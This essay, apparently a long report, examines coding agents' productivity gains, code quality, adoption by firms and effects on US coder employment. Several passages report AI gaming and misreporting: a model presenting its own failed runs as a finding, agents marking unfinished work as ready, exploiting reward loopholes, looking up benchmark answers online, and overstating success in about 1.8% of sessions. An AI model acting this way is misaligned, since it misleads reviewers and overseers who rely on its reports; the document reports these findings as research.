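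Plushcap, a site that summarised Cursor's account of the study, reports that the acceptance rate for the agent's code rose by 6% for each standard deviation of developer experience. In the autocomplete trials, less experienced developers gained more. Using agents well may take different skills, since they work better for people who can plan a task and judge the result, but accepting more code isn't the same as gaining more from it. LeadDev reports that developers asked the agent to write code in nearly two thirds of first messages, while experienced developers were more likely to ask it to explain code or draw up a plan. So even in 2025, some developers were using agents to help make decisions as well as carry them out.

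Sarkar later worked with Cursor on a study of 500 companies between July 2025 and March 2026. Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* reports that better models led developers to use AI more. Demirer and colleagues note that weekly messages to the agent rose by 44% after the release of Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in late 2025, with the increase concentrated in more complex tasks. Developers evidently found the new models useful for work they hadn't given to AI before. That fits poorly with the view that coding was already close to fully automated, but messages measure how much people use a tool, and Cursor makes money when they use it more.

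Figures from another vendor also show a smaller gain in finished work than in code inside companies, where most software is private. Jellyfish's *What 800 Companies Tell Us About AI-assisted Engineering* reports that people who used Cursor daily merged 10.3 pull requests a month, 47% more than their peers' 7.0, and completed 8.0 issues a month, 27% more than their peers' 6.3. (Jellyfish gives the gaps as 33% and 22%, which don't match its own figures.) Completed issues may be a better measure of useful output than releases, because somebody asked for each one. But the daily users were enthusiasts, who may have been more productive than their peers before they had Cursor.

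*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study, by Yeverechyahu and colleagues, that found a larger effect on releases. The study compared shared packages of code in two programming languages, Python and R. After Copilot became available, releases of Python packages rose by 18% relative to R packages, almost twice the 10% that Demirer and colleagues found for autocomplete. Yeverechyahu and colleagues didn't know which developers used Copilot, so the 18% includes packages whose developers didn't use it, and the effect on the others may have been larger.

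The gains may not last. A study by He and colleagues compared 806 GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't. In their first month with Cursor, the projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain had disappeared after two months.

Demirer et al., by contrast, found large effects that held up for 30 weeks. The tools may explain part of the difference, because many of the projects studied by He et al. adopted Cursor before its agent became the default in February 2025. He et al. also followed projects, while Demirer et al. followed people, who can move on to something new when an old project slows down. Users of sync agents did work on more projects. If developers moved on in this way, they stayed productive while some of the projects they had sped up stalled.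 He et al. think the projects slowed because the code had become more complex and harder to change.

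## Tests of the quality and upkeep of agents' code

If agents leave code that is hard to change, as He and colleagues suspect, somebody has to clean it up. But if people have to check, repair and clean up agents' code only because agents still make mistakes, better agents will take over that work too. So it matters how good the code is when an agent delivers it and how hard it is to change later.

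### Work graded like an employee's

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried giving its own work to six AI models. None met its standard for employees on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

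The percentages measure the work against a list of things that Epoch AI would expect from an employee doing the task. A score of 100% would mean that the work meets every item and that Epoch AI could leave the task to the model. In an October round, six earlier models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the top score in that round, with 65%.

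In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that a 65% score doesn't mean AI can do 65% of the job, because models may meet the easy items and miss the hard ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work in, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Somebody has to notice such a mistake, work out its cause and run the experiment again. Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of the models' work, or sent it back for revision, if a person had submitted it.

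Code can run without obvious problems and still give wrong results. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a February test in which the researcher Anson Ho asked Claude Code to rebuild a web page that lets visitors experiment with an economic model with more than forty parameters. Claude Code quickly produced a working page with graphs, but many of its predictions were far from those of the real model. A visitor who didn't know the original would have had little reason to doubt them.

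These results apply only loosely to software engineers, because much of Epoch AI's work is research and design, and the models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. The choice of tasks also affects the headline result, since leaving out tasks that AI can do tends to make it look less capable. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

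Hong also found that two Claude models matched a contractor, though not an employee, at analysing a data centre. A firm that uses AI instead of contractors employs fewer people, even if AI never meets the standard for its own staff.

### Passing the tests but failing the review

Most measures of coding agents rely on automated tests, which check much less than an employer would. The online shop that charged postage twice when customers changed their address might have a test that places an order, changes the address, and checks that the total includes postage once. An agent could pass by copying the postage rates into the checkout file, but somebody would then have to update two lists whenever the rates changed. It could make the program empty and refill the basket, which would lose the customer's discount code. Or it could correct the total only for domestic addresses, because the test uses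 one.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures how often such things happen. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from the histories of 12 open-source projects. An agent has to fix each problem, and its fix counts as a success if it passes automated tests. METR paid four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes by five AI models. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each change. When they rejected one, they said whether the main reason was poor code quality, damage to other code or a failure to solve the problem. The three bad postage fixes would fall into these categories, in that order.

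Reviewers are also inconsistent. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of 47 human-written fixes that their projects had already merged. METR therefore counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, so a model scored 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its changes. On this scale, the models scored on average 24 points lower than on the automated tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

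The adjustment is imprecise because it relies on a sample of 47. The true acceptance rate for human fixes could plausibly be from 55% to 80%, which would put the adjusted rate for the model in the example between about 43% and 62%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. But some gap would remain at either end of the range, since the unadjusted gap was 35 points.

The agents had one attempt at each problem, while a human developer would normally get comments and try again, so the gap isn't a fixed limit on what agents can do, and METR doesn't present it as one. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) cites a study in which maintainers merged 84% of 567 pull requests made with Claude Code. A developer had chosen each of those tasks and could have corrected the agent before anyone else saw the result. The difference between a half and 84% may therefore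 partly reflect the human work that the normal-technology view says will remain.

The agents' faults also became less serious with newer models. The number of acceptable changes barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, but many changes that would have failed the tests with the older model now failed only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the newest model in the study, improved mainly on quality. METR found some evidence that acceptance was rising about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. When it counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12. So there is little reason to think that acceptance will keep falling further behind test scores.

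Test scores can be wrong in other ways. In *Separating signal from noise*, OpenAI notes that tests taken from old pull requests can be too strict, because they were written to check one particular solution and so reject a different but correct fix. METR looked for this and found it in 1 of 27 problems. NIST, the US standards agency, describes how scores can also be too high. The projects fixed these problems long ago, so an agent that gets hold of a newer version of the code can look up the answer.

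Private code avoids that problem. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested agents on ten tasks from companies' own systems, such as correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers from one system to another. In September 2026, Fable 5.1, one of the best models at the time, had the highest score, solving 38.8% of the tasks when run in Claude Code. With only ten tasks, swapping two or three could change the score a lot. Still, the tasks are closer to work on a payroll program than those in most benchmarks.

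### What developers keep and throw away

In ordinary use, developers rarely stop at an agent's first answer. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 working sessions with coding agents from more than 700 open-source projects. The developers had installed a tool that records each session and shows whether the agent or the person wrote each line. By September, 59% of the code that agents wrote had been committed. People had deleted about 30%, and the agents themselves had rewritten most of the rest.

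Code that a developer deletes isn't always wasted. A payroll team that tries three versions of a night-work rule and keeps one deletes two thirds of the code, but it may make a better decision. Developers also corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of their requests. The agent stopped to ask a question in only 3% of turns, so the developer usually had to notice when something was unclear.

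The share of code that survived rose from 44% in the April release of the data to 59% in the September release, which includes the earlier sessions and has more than three times as many in total. If each session counts equally, around two thirds of the code in the newer sessions must have survived. Better models probably explain some of the increase. But the number of projects also more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%, so the later figure also reflects a different mix of people and tools.

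The security results are worse for agents. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that scans code for known kinds of weakness, on each project before and after every commit:

| Who wrote the committed code | New weaknesses per 1,000 lines | Weaknesses fixed per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| People and agent together | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Agent, at least 99% | 0.47 | 0.08 |

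Commits written almost entirely by agents introduced weaknesses at 3.8 times the rate of human-only ones. Baumann and colleagues call the sessions that produced these commits "vibe coding", but they define the term by who wrote the code, not by whether anyone reviewed it. Developers objected to the agent's work about as often in these sessions as in the others, so the figure doesn't show what happens when nobody checks. The higher rate suggests that correcting an agent in conversation doesn't catch the weaknesses that a scanner finds.

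The comparison may be unfair to agents, though. The rate for all commits together is 0.13, close to the human-only rate. If that rate covers the same commits as the table, agent-written commits must contain only a few per cent of the lines, although they come from 41% of the sessions, so the human-only commits must be far larger. If some of those add big files that nobody wrote line by line, the rate per line makes people look more careful than they are. Agents may also have worked more often on code where such weaknesses occur, such as code that handles passwords or database queries. A scanner can also flag harmless code.

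All the developers chose to record their work in public, and 16% of the sessions come from the project of the company that makes the recording tool. When a developer gave up on an agent's work entirely, the tool usually saved nothing, so the data probably overstate how well agents do. Narayanan and Kapoor's figures on what developers ask agents for come from the same collection. The figures are nearly the same in the larger release, where 18% of requests were for an explanation of existing code and 12% were for new code.

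### Changing the code months later

Many of the costs of bad code appear only when somebody has to change it again. To look for them, Agarwal and colleagues studied open-source projects that had started to accept pull requests from autonomous agents, mostly between April and June 2025. In 401 of them, the agent was the first AI tool to leave a visible trace. Another 167 had already used an AI editor such as Cursor or Copilot. The researchers compared each group with similar projects that hadn't adopted agents, using the same method as the earlier study of Cursor:

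| Measure | Agent was the first AI tool | Already used an AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +4%* |
| Lines added | +77% | +1%* |
| Warnings | +18% | +17%* |
| Complexity | +35% | +35% |
| Duplicated code | +8%* | −7%* |
| Comments | +4%* | +19% |

The changes marked with an asterisk are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The warnings come from software that reads code without running it and flags suspicious patterns. The complexity score rises with every condition and loop, and rises more when one sits inside another, because a reader then has to keep more in mind.

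The second group's code became much more complex, but the projects hardly produced more of it. By the sixth month after adoption, they were adding about 45% fewer lines than expected. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a debt that agents leave behind, which will slow people's work later.

It is less clear how much of this agents caused. Complexity in the second group was already unusually high two months before the first pull request from an agent, so something else must have contributed, perhaps the AI editors. Agarwal and colleagues also had difficulty matching projects. They used a statistical model to find projects that looked equally likely to adopt agents, but it could tell adopters from other projects almost perfectly, scoring between 0.92 and 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The adopters and the other projects therefore can't have been very alike. The 35%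 is probably a sign of a real problem, but nobody knows its size yet.

Other results point to less harm. Duplicated code, a common complaint about AI, didn't clearly increase in either group, and comments became more common in one of them, which may help later readers of the code. In Sarkar's study of organisations that use Cursor, neither reversed merges nor bug fixes rose substantially. This is compatible with the rise in complexity, because complex code can work well and still be hard to change.

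Complexity also measures how hard code is for people to read. If agents can change tangled code more easily than people can, a firm might tolerate a payroll program that its engineers can no longer follow, and save the cost of keeping it tidy. The firm would then depend on agents for every later change, and its engineers would find it much harder to take responsibility for the result. If agents struggle with such code too, cleaning it up will create work for engineers, at least for a while.

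### When agents check agents

A second agent could take over much of the checking, as Paxton hopes. How well this works depends on whether the two agents make the same mistakes. Suppose the first agent gets 10% of its changes wrong. If the reviewer misses one in ten of those faults, 1% of all changes go out with a fault, but if it shares enough of the first agent's mistakes to miss half, 5% do. In that case, a third agent of the same kind might catch very few of the remaining faults.

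Some evidence points to shared blind spots. In Epoch AI's November test, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Much of that work was research, and a misleading conclusion may be harder to spot than a bug. But a reviewer that favours work like its own is poorly suited to catching the faults that tests miss, such as a second copy of the postage rates.

Agents sometimes also cheat by satisfying a check without doing the work it is meant to verify. NIST explains that developers reward a model in training for solving tasks, and if a task has a loophole that earns the reward, the model may learn to use loopholes. In one test in *Why do models task game*, an agent has to make a program draw charts faster without spoiling their appearance. The automatic checks on the pull request cover neither requirement. The agent cheats if it marks the change as ready for review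 when the charts are still slow to draw or look wrong. A busy reviewer who sees all the checks passed may well approve the change.

NIST tested models on 40 tasks from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and identified three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a task by finding the answer or a walkthrough online. It identified one such case for the older o3 and none for the other models, which included Anthropic's Opus 4. The models didn't all get the same number of attempts, so these counts don't show which is most likely to cheat.

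Those tasks were security challenges. For everyday coding, Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce, which found that agents seriously overstated their success in 1.8% of the recorded sessions. A reviewer could stop expecting something that rare, but a team that runs 50 sessions a day would still have almost one such case a day.

### How fast the limits are moving

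The Epoch AI results show that progress can be uneven. If the October and November rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model in the test went from 65% to 82% in about a month, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects. According to Import AI (2026), the best success rate on it rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* notes that some of the top model's projects were missing, but that it would have reached 14.6% even if it had failed them all. The index covers architecture and video as well as web applications, so it is a weak measure of software work in particular. It does show that AI can now complete some work graded on the finished product, though most attempts still fail.

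Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that better models alone won't overcome the resistance of the delivery layer. The evidence on quality supports a weaker claim. Better models could avoid most of the faults described here, and some models already do. But the amount of checking doesn't fall in proportion to the number of faults, because a reviewer who doesn't know which changes are bad has to read them all.

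Suppose agents submit 100 changes a week. A change takes 20 minutes to review, a faulty one takes an extra hour to repair, and reviewers find every fault. If an engineer's hour costs $90, each review costs $30. Skipping reviews makes sense only if the faults that slip through cost less than that on average:

| Share of changes with a fault | Hours of review and repair a week | Extra cost of a missed fault at which reviewing pays for itself |
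|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83 | $60 |
| 10% | 43 | $300 |
| 1% | 34 | $3,000 |
| 0.1% | 33 | $30,000 |

Going from 50% to 10% nearly halves the human work, mostly by reducing repairs. Further improvement saves very little until the team stops reading every change, which saves almost all the remaining hours. Better agents could therefore reduce a team's workload only slightly for a long time, then suddenly reduce it a lot. This large drop would come first for software whose failures do little harm, such as a photo filter.

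A payroll firm that loses an average of $50,000 from each missed fault should keep reviewing agents' changes until fewer than about one in 1,700 is wrong. To be 95% sure that agents had reached that rate, its engineers would need to check about 5,000 changes in a row without finding a fault. At 100 changes a week, that would take almost a year, and by then the firm would probably be using a different model.

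## How developers and firms are adopting coding agents

A payroll firm can buy an agent in minutes, but it may need a year to learn which of the agent's changes it can accept without review. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades because of delays like this. Yet *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* calls the adoption of AI in software "exceptionally rapid". Both can be true because adoption happens in steps, as developers get a tool, use it daily, hand whole tasks to it, and change how their team works. The early steps can be fast even if the later ones are slow. But if supporters of the normal-technology view answered every sign of fast uptake by saying that real diffusion hadn't begun, no evidence could count against them. Testing the view therefore requires separate figures for each step.

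### From having a tool to delegating work

Most developers now use AI tools. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, began asking about AI in its annual survey in 2023. The share of respondents who used it rose from 44% that year to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses, and Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) puts that year's share at 83%. The question changed in 2026, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes, and respondents are volunteers, not a random sample.

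More demanding measures give lower figures. The table combines the annual survey, including results from Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), with a smaller survey of 1,100 people in late April, which Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) describes:

| What people do | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Use at least one AI tool at work | 83% | Annual, 2026 |
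| Use agents at work | 59% | April 2026 |
| Use agents at work every day | 37% | April 2026 |
| Use AI to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems | 20% of those who develop with AI | Annual, 2026 |
| Have several agents working together | 16% of those with agents | April 2026 |

Use of agents has grown quickly. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 31% of respondents used them at work, including 14% who did so daily. But the share of people who used no AI also rose, from 14% to 21%, so the April survey probably reached a different mix of people, and the true growth in agent use could be larger or smaller.

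Developers have been slower to delegate work to agents. In April, 63% of respondents rarely or never let agents run entirely unattended, and 60% stopped them from making system changes without approval. In the annual survey, 48% trusted AI's output when they could easily verify it, and only 6.6% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions. Stack Overflow reports that 87% now have some trust in AI, up from 31% a year earlier, but the 87% includes people who trust it only for low-risk tasks.

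Developers let AI write code much sooner than they give it responsibility for that code. Among 7,258 web developers, the average share of code written by AI doubled from 28% to 56% in a year (Askayo, 2026, *The Hype Meets the Data*). The survey's organisers warn that keen users of AI were more likely to respond (beSpacific, *State of Web Dev AI survey*).

Reorganisation is the hardest step to measure. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey report by the programming-tool maker JetBrains, found that AI was being tried almost everywhere but was rarely fully integrated. Temporal's *State of Development 2026* (2026) surveyed 550 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Britain, and concludes that people are working out how to use agents "mostly alone and often guessing". That describes individuals changing their habits more than firms reorganising their teams.

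Individuals' enthusiasm may also be cooling. The software company Atlassian found that the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The tools probably did not become so much less useful while the models improved. Developers may now compare AI with last year's AI instead of with unaided work, and METR's trials show that they can badly misjudge how much time it saves.

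### How professionals supervise agents

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) examines how developers use agents in their daily work. From August to October 2025, the researchers watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each, then interviewed them, and surveyed 99 others. All participants had at least three years of professional experience.

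Of the 13 developers, 11 were building something new, and all 11 controlled the design. Most wrote the plan themselves, while the others revised the agent's draft or had the agent polish theirs. Two of the plans had more than 70 steps, but the developers using them never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Across all participants, the median was 1.8 steps per request. One developer listed three steps for a new feature and told the agent to do only the first.

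Nine developers, working in areas they knew well, carefully reviewed every change. They read the altered lines, ran tests and tried out the program. Some then told the agent what to fix, and others edited the code themselves to avoid explaining the problem again. Three developers on unfamiliar tasks didn't necessarily read the code. They followed the agent's decisions and checked whether the program worked, and two of them stopped the agent from installing extra software. The last developer wrote the code himself and had the agent explain the existing system.

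The title therefore slightly overstates the case. The three developers who relied on the program's behaviour were doing more than vibe coding, but they had the least control in the areas they knew least about. Developers may also take more care when a researcher is watching. The survey has a different bias, because Huang and colleagues emailed 4,141 people active in AI-related projects on GitHub, and only 6% replied.

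Those respondents liked agents, which makes their doubts more informative. Huang and colleagues counted how many described agents as suitable or unsuitable for each kind of work:

| Work | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Routine code that most programs need | 25 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| High-level planning | 13 | 23 |
| Producing code that needs no checking or changes | 5 | 23 |
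| Fitting into existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
| Business rules and specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |

The pattern mostly fits the three-layer argument, since developers were happy to delegate once somebody had decided what to build. But they also delegated writing tests, which belongs to delivery. They were using models from mid-2025, and one respondent had already noticed that tasks no longer needed to be as small as a few months earlier, so the limit of two steps at a time is unlikely to last.

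### The work of watching

Supervising coding agents takes attention as well as time. Willison says he is exhausted by 11 a.m., and Narayanan and Kapoor write that this matches their own experience. In Stack Overflow's annual survey, 31% of daily AI users spend at least four hours a day using it. Engineering leaders also do some of this work, and Atlassian found that they spend more time managing and correcting AI output than developers do.

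The evidence on whether engineers work longer hours is mostly anecdotal, and none of the findings above shows that they do. Business Insider's reporters found engineers who happily spend their weekends building things with the new tools. Those hours are extra work, but no employer imposed them. Respondents to Huang and colleagues' survey rated their enjoyment of working with agents, compared with working without them, at 5.1 out of 6, and two participants in the study said that agents reduced their stress. Developers may find agents both tiring and fun. In Stack Overflow's annual survey, 33% of respondents were unhappy at work and 22% were happy, but a poor job market could explain that as easily as supervision could.

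Fatigue matters for jobs because it limits how much of the agents' work one person can approve. If an engineer can review carefully for only half the day, the firm must either hire a second engineer or accept approvals from a tired one for the other half.

### Why firms change more slowly than their developers

Even with rested reviewers, changes reach customers late if the rest of the process is slow. In *You bought the AI tool. Are your engineers using it?*, Kapani (2026) reports that Rebecca Murphey of Swarmia, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, sees companies wait for tests to finish or for a release that is two or three days away. If a fix takes four hours to write and then waits two days, an agent that writes it in ten minutes gets it to customers only slightly sooner. Better models won't shorten the wait unless the firm also releases more often. Agents could help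 with that by writing the automated tests that make frequent releases safer.

Agents also lack knowledge that nobody has written down. When developers need a specific answer, 72% go to the people they work with, 63% to the code and 60% to documentation, according to Stack Overflow's annual survey. One of Huang and colleagues' respondents described an agent that focused on code details, missed the context and changed much more than necessary. If only the payroll manager knows that one warehouse has its own night-work agreement, somebody must write that down before an agent can apply it. Recording such rules is slow, but the firm has to do it only once for each rule.

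Old systems have this problem, and their code is also unusual. Another respondent found that an agent "often wrote custom code for pre-existing functions in core libraries", which leaves a company with two versions to maintain. By contrast, one of the 13 developers whom Huang and colleagues observed used agents to move a project to React, a library for building web pages, in three days instead of an expected two weeks. He didn't think his team had found any bugs since. Huang and colleagues suspect that React's popularity helped. There are no public examples of the code in a company's own twenty-year-old payroll system, though O'Reilly's more recent account of agents modernising old code suggests that this obstacle is shrinking.

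The effect of security and compliance rules is harder to assess. In the April survey, 55% of people in financial technology used agents daily but only 31% in banking, a gap that stricter rules at banks could explain. Yet healthcare and government, which also have strict rules, were at 36% and 35%, close to the overall figure of 37%. Among full-stack developers, who work on both the parts of a program that users see and the parts they don't, 63% disagreed that their employer's IT and security policies were a barrier. Some people may bypass the policies. About 5% of engineers in a survey by the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer (2026) had both a work and a personal subscription, in some cases to use a tool that their employer hadn't approved.

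### Usage targets and the cost of agents

In spring 2026, many managers treated heavy use of AI as an achievement in itself. AI companies charge by the token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes, so engineers called the practice "tokenmaxxing". At Meta, a leaderboard tracked the token use of more than 85,000 employees and listed the top 250, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Microsoft and Salesforce set minimum spending targets, and some engineers met them by asking AI pointless questions or building prototypes they never meant to ship, according to daily.dev's *The Pulse*. The Pragmatic Engineer also cites a Financial Times report that Amazon staff used AI for unnecessary tasks to raise their scores.

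Business Insider's "Great Coding Reset" series covers what happened next, in May and June. In late May, Uber's chief operating officer said the rising cost of tokens was becoming unacceptable, and Amazon ended its leaderboard. By June, companies had moved from experimenting to containing costs, according to The News International's *AI is reshaping software engineering, here's what developers say* (2026), which summarises the series and describes a boom that collapsed almost as fast as it arrived.

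The collapse was mainly in unlimited spending. Large companies now cap employees' use and send only the hardest requests to the most expensive models, The Information's *Cognition’s Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers* reports. In October, Amazon was telling engineers that not every task needs AI, according to *Our most prolific engineers have demonstrated* (Kobie, 2026). The April survey took place while some employers still rewarded use for its own sake, so some of the daily use it recorded may have had no other purpose.

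Cost alone is a weak reason not to use agents. An agent that costs $1,000 a month pays for itself once it saves about 9% of the working time of a developer on the US median wage, provided the developer does something useful with that time. Few firms know whether their agents save that much. Only 31% of organisations in LeadDev's survey of nearly 600 people measure the effect of their AI tools, up from 18% a year earlier, and another 48% are still working out how to. The head of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, said on a podcast that firms should rank engineers by what they produce instead of by how many tokens they use (Fortune, 2026). That would be an improvement, but the records from GitHub show how hard it is to count what engineers produce.

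### What electric motors did for factories

Judging engineers by how many tokens they use is like judging a factory by its electricity bill. Narayanan and Kapoor use factories, the standard example of slow reorganisation, in *AI as Normal Technology*. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts that ran through the building, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. The machines had to stand within reach of the shafts, even if that meant carrying the work back and forth.

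Factories began to electrify in the 1890s. Many owners just replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which gained them little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. But this required new buildings, new ways of managing production and workers with different training. Electricity overtook steam only around 1920, and the change wasn't complete until the 1940s.

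A firm that gives every engineer a coding agent but keeps its fortnightly releases and line-by-line reviews is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept its old layout. The comparison explains how adoption can be fast while the gains are small. It doesn't show that software firms will need fifty years to adapt, as factories did, and there are good reasons to expect them to move faster.

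An engineer can try a new coding agent for about $20 a month, whereas a factory owner who switched to electric power had to write off a working building. Claude Code came out in early 2025, and by 2026 it had reached 78% adoption in LeadDev's survey. Half of respondents named it as their most actively used tool. Kapani's article calls this figure "daily use" and contrasts it with the 78%, but it doesn't show that the other adopters had stopped using Claude Code. Unlike electric motors, agents can also help with the reorganisation itself, by documenting old code or writing missing tests.

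New firms can skip the reorganisation. Three engineers who start a payroll company around agents have no old review process to dismantle, and if they can charge less, established firms must adapt or lose customers. Very small firms like this may already be more common. The share of Stack Overflow's survey respondents working in one-person organisations rose from 4% to 10% in a year, and Stack Overflow suggests that agents are helping people to work alone. But the share who called themselves freelance or self-employed barely changed, so part of the rise may come from how people answered the question.

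Even a firm built around agents depends on how quickly customers adopt its software. A company that has used the same payroll provider for ten years won't move 2,000 employees' pay to a three-person start-up just because it is cheaper. It will want to know who to call when wages are wrong and whether the start-up will still exist next year. Adoption of this kind of software could take many years, even if suppliers reorganise quickly. Users of a photo app can switch in an evening, so engineers who make such apps have less time to adapt.

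## Total employment and job advertisements

If firms reorganise as slowly as the normal-technology view predicts, few engineers should have lost their jobs to agents yet. The most detailed evidence for the United States is *AI and Coder Employment*, by Crane and Soto (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve Board. They found that the number of "coders" kept growing after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but much more slowly than before. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this to support their view, while others report it as a sign of harm.

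### Who counts as a coder

Crane and Soto use O*NET, an occupational database that rates the importance of programming in each job from 1 to 5. They set a cut-off of 2.76, just high enough to exclude computer managers. The resulting group makes up 3.7% of US workers. Software developers are only 37% of the group, which also includes programmers, database administrators, physicists and people who run computer-controlled machine tools.

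Developers were nearly excluded. O*NET has no programming score for them, and when Crane and Soto estimated one from the official list of developers' tasks, they got 2.28, because the list mostly describes design, planning and meetings. They replaced this score with a 4, since many developers had described their jobs to the Census Bureau in terms such as "write code".

### Separating coders from their industries

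Growth could have slowed only because the industries that employ coders had a few bad years. To check, Crane and Soto predicted how many coders there would have been if coders had stayed a constant share of each industry's workforce. Suppose that 60% of coders work at software firms and 40% at banks. If the number of other staff grows by 5% at the software firms and not at all at the banks, the number of coders should grow by 3%. If it grows by only 1%, something that affected coders in particular must explain the 2-point gap.

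Crane and Soto made this prediction month by month, using a household survey that covers every industry. They then compared the actual number of coders, *e*, with the predicted number, *Z*:

ln *e* − ln *Z* = α + β₁*D* + β₂*t* + β₃*Dt*

Here *t* is time in years, and *D* is 0 before November 2022 and 1 from then on. β₂ is the rate at which coders were already drifting away from the prediction, and β₃ is the change in that rate after ChatGPT. The last column of the table gives β₃ in percentage points:

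| Industries | Growth in coders a year, before | Growth a year, after | Change | Change after removing industry effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.9% | 1.0% | −3.9 | −3.2 |
| Coder-intensive (over 10% coders) | 6.1% | −0.1% | −6.2 | −3.6 |
| Other | 3.9% | 1.9% | −2.0 | −3.0 |

Industry conditions explain less than a fifth of the overall slowdown. They matter more in coder-intensive industries, where they account for 2.7 points of the 6.2-point slowdown. Those industries hired unusually fast during the pandemic, and by 2025 their total employment was about where Crane and Soto would have expected from its pre-2020 growth.

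### From a slower rate to missing jobs

Crane and Soto apply a shortfall of 3% a year for three years to 5.735 million coders and get roughly 500,000 missing jobs. Extending the unrounded rate of 3.2 points a year to January 2026 puts employment 9.7% below what it would have been, or 560,000 jobs on the same base. Strictly, the base should be the larger number of coders who would have had jobs without the slowdown. If actual employment grew by 1% a year to about 5.9 million, the shortfall is closer to 640,000. The 95% confidence interval for the yearly rate is wide, from about 2.0 to 4.5 points.

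Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs. Many of the people who would have become coders found other work, perhaps in management jobs that now use their coding skills. AI may also have raised demand for workers elsewhere in the economy, an effect the study can't measure. Crane and Soto also saw no break in coders' average wages in 2022, although a shift towards more experienced staff could have hidden one.

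The figure also applies less well to software engineers than it appears to. Crane and Soto repeated the analysis for other groups of coders:

| Group | Change in annual growth, in points | Same, leaving out 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All coders | −3.2 | −4.4 |
| Coders except software developers | −4.2 | −7.0 |
| Stricter definition, a quarter fewer people | −2.8 | −1.3 |
| Stricter definition, half as many people | −1.2 | +1.7 |

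Software developers should make up nearly three quarters of the smallest group, going by Crane and Soto's ranking of occupations. That group's slowdown of 1.2 points can't be reliably distinguished from zero, and it becomes a speed-up when 2022 and 2023 are left out. Crane and Soto treat these results as a check on their method and warn that a smaller group gives noisier estimates. But the pattern suggests that much of the slowdown happened in other coding jobs, which helps Narayanan and Kapoor's case. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* presents the 3-point slowdown as a finding about software engineers and mentions only in a footnote how broad the group behind that figure is.

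### Whether AI caused the slowdown

The study dates the break to November 2022, more than two years before coding agents came into use. Few firms could have changed their hiring plans because of ChatGPT that month, and the gap between actual and predicted employment widened significantly only in mid-2024. That delay is plausible if managers waited to see how good the models became. A statistical test that searches for breaks without a date set in advance finds one in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Crane and Soto suspect that the test merged the end of the pandemic with the effect of ChatGPT.

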